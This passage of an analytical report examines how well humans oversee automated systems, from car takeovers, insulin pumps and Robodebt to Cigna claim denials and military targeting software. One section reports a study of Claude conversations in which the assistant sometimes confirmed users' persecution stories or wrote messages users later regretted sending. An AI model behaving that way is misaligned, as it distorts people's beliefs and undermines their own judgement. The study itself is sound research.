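Drivers need more time to take over from an automated car than many people expect. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone. Many of these experiments involved an urgent hazard, which makes people react quickly. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over without any emergency, the drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds and 800 metres in 26 seconds.

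Under the United Nations rule for level 3 motorway systems, the car signals the driver to take over and, except in a severe failure, waits at least ten seconds before it starts to bring itself to a stop. The slowest driver in the simulator would need more than ten seconds, so the car's ability to stop safely is as important as the warning.

Level 2 systems have no such notice period, so they depend on the driver's attention. In 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), finished investigating Tesla's Autopilot, another level 2 system. It had enough data on 109 crashes. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 for at least ten. These drivers had time to react, as the operator in Uber's fatal test-car crash would have had if she had been watching. The figures don't show whether Autopilot crashes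 more often than human drivers, because they cover only crashes.

NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system that people could use so freely. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and restrictions through a software update. Because crashes continued, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the update worked. In October 2025 it began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and broken other traffic laws.

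The weakness was common across the industry. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated systems. It rated 11 "poor" and one "acceptable", and gave none its top rating. A sensor that checks for hands on the steering wheel can't detect whether the driver is watching a film. A camera that follows the driver's eyes is a better check, although a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. Since July 2026, the European Union has required every new car to have a system that warns distracted drivers.

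### Insulin pumps and the problem of meals

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Many wear an automated pump, one of the few AI-enabled control loops that a person lives with day and night. Gaube and colleagues use the pump to illustrate their framework. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, usually every few minutes. Software predicts how the level will change and adjusts the slow background supply of insulin. The next reading shows the effect, and the cycle repeats, often while the person sleeps.

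The wearer still has a good deal to do. Before a meal they estimate the carbohydrates and approve a larger dose, called a bolus. A typical calculation is:

**bolus = carbohydrates / carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) / sensitivity − insulin still active**

Suppose a person is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate and needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams. Their glucose is 10 millimoles per litre, their target is 6, and one unit lowers their glucose by 2. One unit from an earlier dose is still active. The dose for the meal, called a bolus, is 60/10 + (10 − 6)/2 − 1 = 7 units. If the meal contains only 40 grams, the person gets two units too many, which could take their glucose 4 below the target, to a dangerously low 2. The pump can cut the background supply, but it can't take back insulin it has already delivered, so the person has to eat sugar.

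Insulin dosing for meals is hard to automate because of delays. Food can raise glucose within minutes, but the sensor's reading lags behind the blood by several minutes, and insulin under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect. A pump that waits for glucose to rise therefore acts too late. If it compensates with a large dose, the insulin may still be working after the food has been absorbed, and glucose falls too far. Wiener described this danger of correcting strongly after a delay. The wearer can prevent it by telling the pump about a meal ten minutes before eating, when the sensor can't yet detect it.

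Petrovski and colleagues (2023) compared two ways for 34 adolescents to announce meals to the same kind of insulin pump. Those who counted carbohydrates precisely spent 80.3% of the time in the target glucose range, while those who chose from a few fixed meal sizes spent 73.5%, a difference of about 1.6 hours a day. Some families would reasonably accept less time in range to avoid precise counting.

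Fully automatic versions need no announcements. Boughton and colleagues (2023) tested one on 26 adults with type 1 diabetes whose glucose had been poorly controlled. They spent 50.0% of the time in range, compared with 36.2% with an ordinary pump and a sensor. The difference is over three hours a day, but 50.0% is still well below the 70% that doctors usually recommend. In a trial by Daly and colleagues (2023), 26 adults with type 2 diabetes, who often still make some insulin, spent 66.3% of the time in range, compared with 32.3% with their usual treatment. Both trials were small and lasted eight weeks for each treatment. They suggest that full automation is already useful for people who struggle to announce their meals, while people who announce them reliably may do better by continuing.

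The wearer also has to respond to alarms and recognise when the system is working from bad information. Lying on the sensor can produce a false low reading, a wireless connection can drop, and a blocked tube can stop the insulin. Gaube and colleagues list five responses: accept the software's recommendation, override it with a manual dose, temporarily change the glucose target, check glucose with a finger prick, or switch the automation off. They warn that people may ignore frequent alarms, or trust the display over symptoms such as shaking and sweating.

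People who use insulin pumps have help overseeing them. Parents or a school nurse may watch a child's readings, and clinicians typically review the records every three months to adjust the settings. But those records can leave out exercise or illness, which the clinician needs to know about to interpret an unusual week.

### Handing over judgement in conversation

People can also lose control to an assistant that never spends money, steers or delivers a drug. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who's in Charge?*, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely reveals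 someone's values.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, the assistant confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software.

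The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken actions that conflicted with their values in 0.018%. In the second group, people sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had written and then regretted it, with some saying "it wasn't me".

These rates may be too high or too low. An AI model rated the conversations, and in a test over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a person's. But the scale has only four levels, so "moderate" and "severe" ratings of the same conversation count as agreement. The "moderate" level can also include someone who regularly asks what to do about important decisions, which may be harmless. However, the rates miss the many people who regret a message but never return to tell the assistant. At 100 million conversations a day,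 even a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more positively than average. One reply is that people know what they are doing. Someone who dreads writing to their landlord may be glad to send an assistant's letter word for word and spend the evening with friends. Sharma and colleagues partly agree. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself, and note that people who rely on satellite navigation lose the skill of steering by the stars without losing control of their lives. They also acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a real desire to defer.

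This is a good defence of delegating a letter, because the sender can read it and see whether it serves their purpose. It is weaker for beliefs, because someone who has come to believe that their family is spying on them can't use that belief to judge whether the assistant has helped. Most users who had acted on such beliefs expressed no regret, so their approval is poor evidence that they chose well.

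An approval gate wouldn't help the person who regrets a message, since they already approved it by pressing "send". Writing their own rough version before asking the assistant for a draft might help more, because they could then see what it had changed.

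## Economic use: decisions about jobs, credit, insurance and benefits

When software turns down an application for a loan, a job or a benefit, the organisation's staff check the decision, but the applicant suffers from any mistake, often without knowing that software played a part. This differs from personal use, such as a shopping assistant, where the person who checks the software also bears the consequences of its mistakes.

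### From data to decision

In a typical example, a bank's lending system collects the application form and a credit agency's records, and a model turns them into a score from 0 to 100. A rule then compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 60, an applicant with 61 gets the loan and one with 59 gets a refusal letter. A refusal could be wrong because the records include a debt that belongs to somebody with the same name, the model undervalues part-time earnings, or the bank set the threshold too high.

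A reviewer can check decisions before applicants receive them, hear appeals afterwards, or study a sample. Suppose a bank refuses credit to 10,000 people a year and 500 of those refusals are wrong. Reviewers who read every refusal before it is sent have a chance to correct all 500. If the bank waits for appeals, and 5% of people appeal whether or not the refusal was wrong, reviewers see only 25 of the 500.

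A random sample of 400 refusals would contain about 20 wrong ones, so reviewing it would help even fewer people directly. But the bank would learn that roughly one refusal in 20 is wrong, and perhaps why. Appeals are a poor guide to the error rate, because people with time, confidence and documents are more likely to appeal.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed the staff review that came before a decision. People on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depends on those earnings. For years before the scheme, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with the annual figures that employers gave the tax office. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview of the official inquiry, describes how staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and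 the strongest signs of overpayment. Before the department could demand money, an officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records.

Under Robodebt, the annual figure was enough to raise a debt. The system prompted recipients to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, or simply confirmed the figure, it spread the amount evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.

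Suppose a shop worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and then received benefits for 13 fortnights with no earnings. The worker reported all this correctly. The system divides the A$26,000 by 26 and treats the worker as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), the worker appears to have been overpaid A$450 in each fortnight on benefits. The worker owes nothing, but the system calculates a debt of A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the scheme's 10% penalty.

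The department had reason to expect that many people wouldn't reply, since only about 40% had made contact in the 2015 pilots. It wrote to old addresses about pay from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It also left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system.

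After Robodebt launched in full in September 2016, it sent out 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had previously reviewed in a year. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

Putting a person back in the process would not have been enough, though, because an officer told to average income would have produced the same false debts. The law based benefits on actual fortnightly income, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with it. The old process protected people because officers had to look for each person's actual earnings in each fortnight, which the system didn't have. When the online system failed, the department brought in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, but the averaging continued.

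Appeals didn't stop it either. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a number of debts because an average couldn't prove that someone had been overpaid. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but otherwise ignored its reasoning. This was easier because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. An appeal system can correct a faulty rule only if somebody has a duty to apply the result to everyone else affected by the rule.

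The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and reported that the scheme's rules met the legal requirements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the original proposal for the cabinet. It found both guilty of serious corrupt conduct but cleared four other people of corruption.

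In November 2019, the government stopped using averages alone to establish debts, after its senior lawyer advised that they were not enough. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, a plain explanation of how the process works, and access to the rules and algorithms for independent experts. It also asked the government to consider a body to audit such systems. Services Australia says the government accepted all 56 recommendations at least in principle. But an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) argues that nothing has changed on the legal framework or the audit body, and describes a newer system in which a reviewer can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again. Such a reviewer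 can't correct a fault in the system's rules.

### The Cigna reviews

At Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, a doctor signed each denial. The news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on the process, called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"). Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the billed procedure necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial.

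Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that they signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took about ten seconds to sign 50. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, and the average time per claim was 1.2 seconds.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary and Cigna paid. Few patients reach an independent review, and Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal.

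Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) also said that the software matches codes and is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, a fuller reply, states that Cigna uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way. According to Cigna, the check doesn't deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment. Cigna also said that most patients face no extra cost because doctors in its network shouldn't bill them, that a doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and that the savings go to its clients and customers.

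The low stakes and the chance to resubmit do make a mistaken denial less harmful than refusing someone an operation. Whether the software counts as AI matters less, since a doctor who can't see the file can't check a simple list any more than a complex model. The 94% figure also doesn't answer the main criticism, because it covers the claims that no doctor had to read and doesn't show how many of the other 6% Cigna denied wrongly. Cigna says that its medical directors review those claims. They had the skill and authority to change the outcome, but they didn't have the patient's record in front of them, and nobody can review one in 1.2 seconds.

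ProPublica also found out why Cigna extended the process to a certain nerve test. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for the test without review. It estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. On those figures, paying a claim costs the insurer less than examining it properly, and denying it unread costs even less, but only because patients and their doctors bear the cost of the mistakes.

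### Whether a reviewer removes bias or adds it

Reviewers who have time to use their own judgement also bring their own preferences. In the experiment with about 1,400 professionals that the EDPS cites, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied how these preferences combine with an AI system's bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024) first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In a separate game, they received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

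The researchers used the results to train models that recommended whom to hire or lend to. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality, which reduced accuracy from over 91% to 84.5%.

Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a generic one. The researchers told them which kind they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

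| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | No clear preference | Still favoured Germans |
| Generic model | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair models than the generic ones, and they followed neither closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model's advice.

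The reviewers therefore failed to remove the generic models' gender bias and added a nationality bias of their own. The generic models turned the reviewers' preference for women into a preference for men, and reviewers with a fair model, which ignored nationality, still favoured Germans. The reviewers may have diluted the generic models' bias by following them so loosely, but the researchers could have measured this only by comparing the reviewers' choices with those of the models alone.

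Adding up numbers is a poor stand-in for a job, and the professionals knew only six facts about each applicant. A recruiter who can interview people might judge them better. But real recruiters rarely get a warning that their software discriminates. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, but participants' choices reflected the racial bias in the simulated AI's recommendations.

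In follow-up interviews, the European professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing that guidance, monitoring outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. An employer could start by checking each quarter which applicants its reviewers moved up or down against the system's advice, since bias is rarely visible in a single override but may show as a pattern across 200.

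### What the law requires of the reviewer

**Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)** gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

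A lender might avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever a credit agency's score implies. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, since the bank doesn't know how the agency reached the score and the agency says it decided nothing. A bank's review is real only if the loan officer considers facts beyond the score and is free to lend to someone with a low score.

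Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending regulation delaying them came into force on 27 July. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the date is now 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. These uses include recruitment and dismissal, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance.

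Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each of these decisions. A hospital or bank could comply by providing a well-designed override button, even if nobody uses it. Real review would require an overseer who can recognise a bad output in the time available and has done so in a test. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime, so the delay to Article 14 doesn't leave people in Europe without protection.

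**California** has separate rules for businesses in general and for health insurers. Its privacy regulations on automated decisions cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Most businesses already using such technology must comply from January 2027. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. This is one of the clearest legal definitions of a reviewer, although it sets no minimum review time or share of errors the reviewer must catch.

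California's law on health insurers, in force since January 2025, forbids software from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and their individual circumstances. Signing 50 denials in ten seconds would plainly violate this requirement in any plan the law covers. The law applies to AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer could not avoid it by arguing that its system only matches codes. It also covers reviews after treatment.

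**The US Department of Homeland Security**, which handles disaster aid, immigration and border security, revised its AI directive in 2026. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the directive still prohibits relying solely on AI output to deny government benefits, make arrests or impose civil penalties. An official who refuses disaster aid would therefore need some other ground, such as an inspector's report on the house. The directive also requires human oversight of "high-impact" uses, where the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. But the revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the prohibitions, if other law and policy allow it and the officer documents the reasons. The directive therefore protects people denied aid less than a statute would, because the department can suspend the rule itself.

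Surveys suggest that organisations usually keep a person somewhere in the process. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. However, 46% of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, so it is doubtful that all their reviewers could meet a test like California's.

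### How many reviewers it takes

Whatever the law requires, an organisation can work out whether it has enough staff to do it:

**reviewers needed = cases per week × minutes per case / (60 × review hours per person per week)**

Suppose a benefits agency's system proposes refusing 2,000 claims a week. After meetings, training, breaks and leave, each reviewer has about 25 hours a week to review cases.

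| Minutes per case | Reviews per hour | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5, to read the system's summary | 12 | 7 |
| 15, to read the whole file | 4 | 20 |
| 60, to read the file and speak to the applicant | 1 | 80 |

If the agency hires 20 reviewers and the caseload rises to 3,000, they have 10 minutes per case instead of 15. The agency can add staff, let applicants wait or accept quicker reviews. Managers will notice a higher wage bill or a growing queue, but they may not notice hurried reviews. The agency should therefore set a minimum review time before the caseload rises, and hold back any refusals that reviewers don't have time to check.

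Targets can shorten reviews even when the caseload is steady. An article reposted by PNHP, a US doctors' group, reports that Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, a decision made before treatment on whether to cover it. Debbie Day, a former medical director there, recalled colleagues saying they couldn't do these cases well in that time. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We're Reading*. Four minutes may be plenty for a routine request but far too little for a rare cancer, so an average target does most harm in the cases that most need a doctor.

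By the same arithmetic, the 20,000 reviews a year done before Robodebt would have required about 35 officers, assuming that an officer took two hours to read each file and obtain the pay records, and worked 46 weeks a year. Checking Robodebt's 20,000 notices a week in the same way would have required 1,600 officers. The department could have hired them, or sent only as many notices as its existing officers could check.

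## Military use: human judgment over the use of force

A reviewer can restore a benefit months after an agency wrongly refuses it, but nobody can reverse an air strike, so all the useful checking has to happen before the weapon arrives. The people at risk, such as a family whose house an army has wrongly marked as a command post, can't point out the mistake because they don't know they are on a list.

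### From finding a target to assessing the strike

The US military divides an attack on a newly discovered target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call the sequence the "kill chain". Suppose an army is looking for a truck that has been firing rockets from farmland:

| Step | What AI can do | What a person can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Search hours of drone video for vehicles that look like rocket launchers | Whether this one might be a farm lorry carrying pipes |
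| Fix | Match the picture with radio signals and satellite images to confirm the position | Whether the sources are recent and independent of each other |
| Track | Keep a camera on the truck and predict its route | Whether the crew has left or civilians have come close |
| Target | Rank the truck against other targets, propose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians | Whether the attack is lawful and worth that harm |
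| Engage | Steer the weapon, or choose what it hits | Whether to call off the attack |
| Assess | Compare pictures from before and after | Whether the weapon hit the right thing, and if not, why |

The fourth step requires most of the legal and moral judgement. Under the law of war, attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate that four people live in the farmhouse beside the truck, but there is no agreed scale for training it to judge whether destroying one launcher is worth their lives.

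Recommendation software works mainly in the first four steps. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military. It combines intelligence and proposes targets, and people then decide whether to attack them with ordinary weapons. With an autonomous weapon, someone launches it into an area, and it selects and attacks targets itself.

Public debate has mostly been about the weapons. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that this overlooks the software that directs the weapons, which is increasingly where the decision to use force is made. They want the US definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would close one gap, but the definition would still exclude software that waits for a person's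 approval, however quickly the person gives it.

### The time budget

US forces reported that they struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in 2026. A day has 86,400 seconds, which makes one target about every 86 seconds. To keep up, an army needs this many reviewers at work at any moment:

**reviewers = time to review one target / time between targets**

If each review takes 20 minutes, or 1,200 seconds, the answer is 1,200 / 86.4, or about 14 people.

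| Time per target | Reviewers working at any moment | Staff for three eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 4 | 12 |
| 20 minutes | 14 | 42 |
| 60 minutes | 42 | 126 |

These are small numbers for a large military. According to CSIS, the US used 155 aircraft and hundreds of people to rescue the two-person crew of one fighter jet shot down over Iran in April. So an army that spends 20 seconds on each target has chosen to, at least for targets that can wait.

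The 86 seconds is also an average interval between strikes and doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. Planners usually prepare the targets for an opening attack well in advance and may have studied some for months. But reviews go out of date, so somebody still has to check for changes shortly before the strike. Targets can also arrive in bursts. If 200 of the 1,000 needed a 20-minute review within the same hour, the army would need about 67 reviewers at once.

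More staff can't help when the threat is already in the air. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, so that it will arrive in 67 seconds. If the crew takes 10 seconds to notice it, 20 to understand what it is and 15 to decide, and the defence needs another 10 to work, the crew can stop it in 55 seconds. But if a second missile arrives at the same time and the same officer has to deal with them one after the other, the second will hit the ship. Navies and air-defence units therefore have systems that can fire without waiting for approval.

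### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft. In March a battery hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew thought it was coming for them. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, that the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and that the Patriot crew's training had concentrated on general threats instead of on spotting false alarms.

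In April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the episode in *Army of None* (2018). By his account, the system was in automatic mode, and an order to make the launchers ready was enough for it to fire.

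A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers had expected. In Iraq, however, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be about friendly aircraft. Operators who had learned to trust the alarms in preparation for heavy missile attacks would have no reason to expect this.

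The basic facts of both cases are well established because the victims were on the same side and their governments investigated. When the victims are civilians in enemy territory, outsiders usually learn much less.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts by six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers of a system called Lavender. The officers said Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group, and early in the war marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample and found that about 10% of the marks were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

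If these figures are right, one person could have checked all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and roughly 3,700 of the people on the list didn't belong there. Confirming the target's sex would catch only the women among them. The process formally kept a human in the loop, but a reviewer with 20 seconds and one fact to check has too little time and information to change many outcomes. In experiments such as Horowitz and Kahn's, people sometimes changed their answer about an aircraft on an AI's advice, which is a further reason to doubt quick checks made after a recommendation.

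The Israeli army denied the central claims. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examine each target independently. Both sides agree that software organised information about suspects and that people made the final decision, but they disagree about whether the software scored people and how carefully reviewers examined the targets. The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly consistent, but no outsider has seen the records of review times and rejected targets that could settle this.

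### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Military Times reports that UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 people killed, including more than 100 children under 12. US military investigators said American forces probably carried out the strike.

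The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International found from satellite pictures that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated it from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. By the time of the attack, the school had been open for several years and had its own website.

The role of AI is still unknown. In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether it had used Maven to identify the school as a target. As of September, the Pentagon had not released its investigators' findings, according to Military Times. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if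 any, Claude had played.

An old database entry could have caused this strike without any AI. A person with internet access could probably have found the school in 20 minutes, and so could software. In Bloomberg's report on US targeting, carried by NDTV, experts hope that automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps would flag such conflicts for a person to examine. If the cause was old data, more automation at the "fix" step might have saved the children. If staff ignored warnings because a system ranked the target highly, the fault was in the review. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, and the unpublished inquiry is the best chance of finding out.

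At a congressional hearing in September, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon disclose in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI was involved, which the law doesn't require. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, wanted the military to review its strikes afterwards and record whether AI-assisted systems had identified the targets correctly. Without such records, an army can't know how often the people who approve its strikes catch the systems' errors.

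### Drones that finish the attack alone

Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS. Most need a constant radio link to a pilot. Jamming, a hill or distance can cut that link, often in the last part of the flight, when the drone is low and close to the enemy.

Terminal guidance is meant to deal with this. The pilot finds a vehicle on the video and marks it. Software on the drone then follows the marked shape and steers towards it, even if the pilot loses the video. In an earlier 2025 CSIS paper, Bondar wrote that such guidance can raise the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

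A person still chooses the target, so the drone is much closer to a guided missile than to a machine that searches for its own targets. But once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside the vehicle, just as nobody can call back an artillery shell in flight. Unlike a shell, the drone can also lose sight of the marked vehicle behind smoke and lock on to a similar one. Both problems are much more likely if the drone flies alone for several minutes than for a few seconds.

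CSIS describes Russia's V2U drone as fully autonomous, but also says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike. The technology seems to be at an early stage, though some drones already search for targets themselves under limited conditions.

### What the US directive requires

The main U.S. rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

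The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. An autonomous weapon that an operator can watch and stop is classed as "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The Ukrainian drone that follows a marked vehicle would be semi-autonomous.

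A specific group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan (2026) gives an example in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander chose, and who is responsible if they hit something else.

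Neither the directive nor any other agreed source defines "appropriate". Tan cites a 2016 statement to the United Nations in which the United States explained that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the situation. That is reasonable, since a ship under missile attack and a patrol in a town need different rules, but it also makes the standard hard to fail.

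Other parts of the directive are easier to check. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input. Its controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and how to switch it off. The military must test it under realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to deceive it.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Several kinds are exempt:

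- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against objects such as incoming missiles
- systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jammers

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in urgent cases. The directive also excludes cyber operations and anything that isn't a weapon system, so recommendation software can influence every step before the attack without going through this review.

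Outsiders can't judge how well the review works, because the Pentagon discloses very little about which weapons have gone through it. Tan takes the directive to mean that the military doesn't currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, and knows of no report to the contrary, but the Pentagon hasn't said so directly. The directive includes a procedure for approving such weapons and doesn't ban them.

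There is better evidence about the Pentagon's wider guidelines on responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of more than 300 military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements didn't align with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of this. The office that helps staff apply the guidelines was allowed to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

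### From approval to monitoring

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document. Its chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

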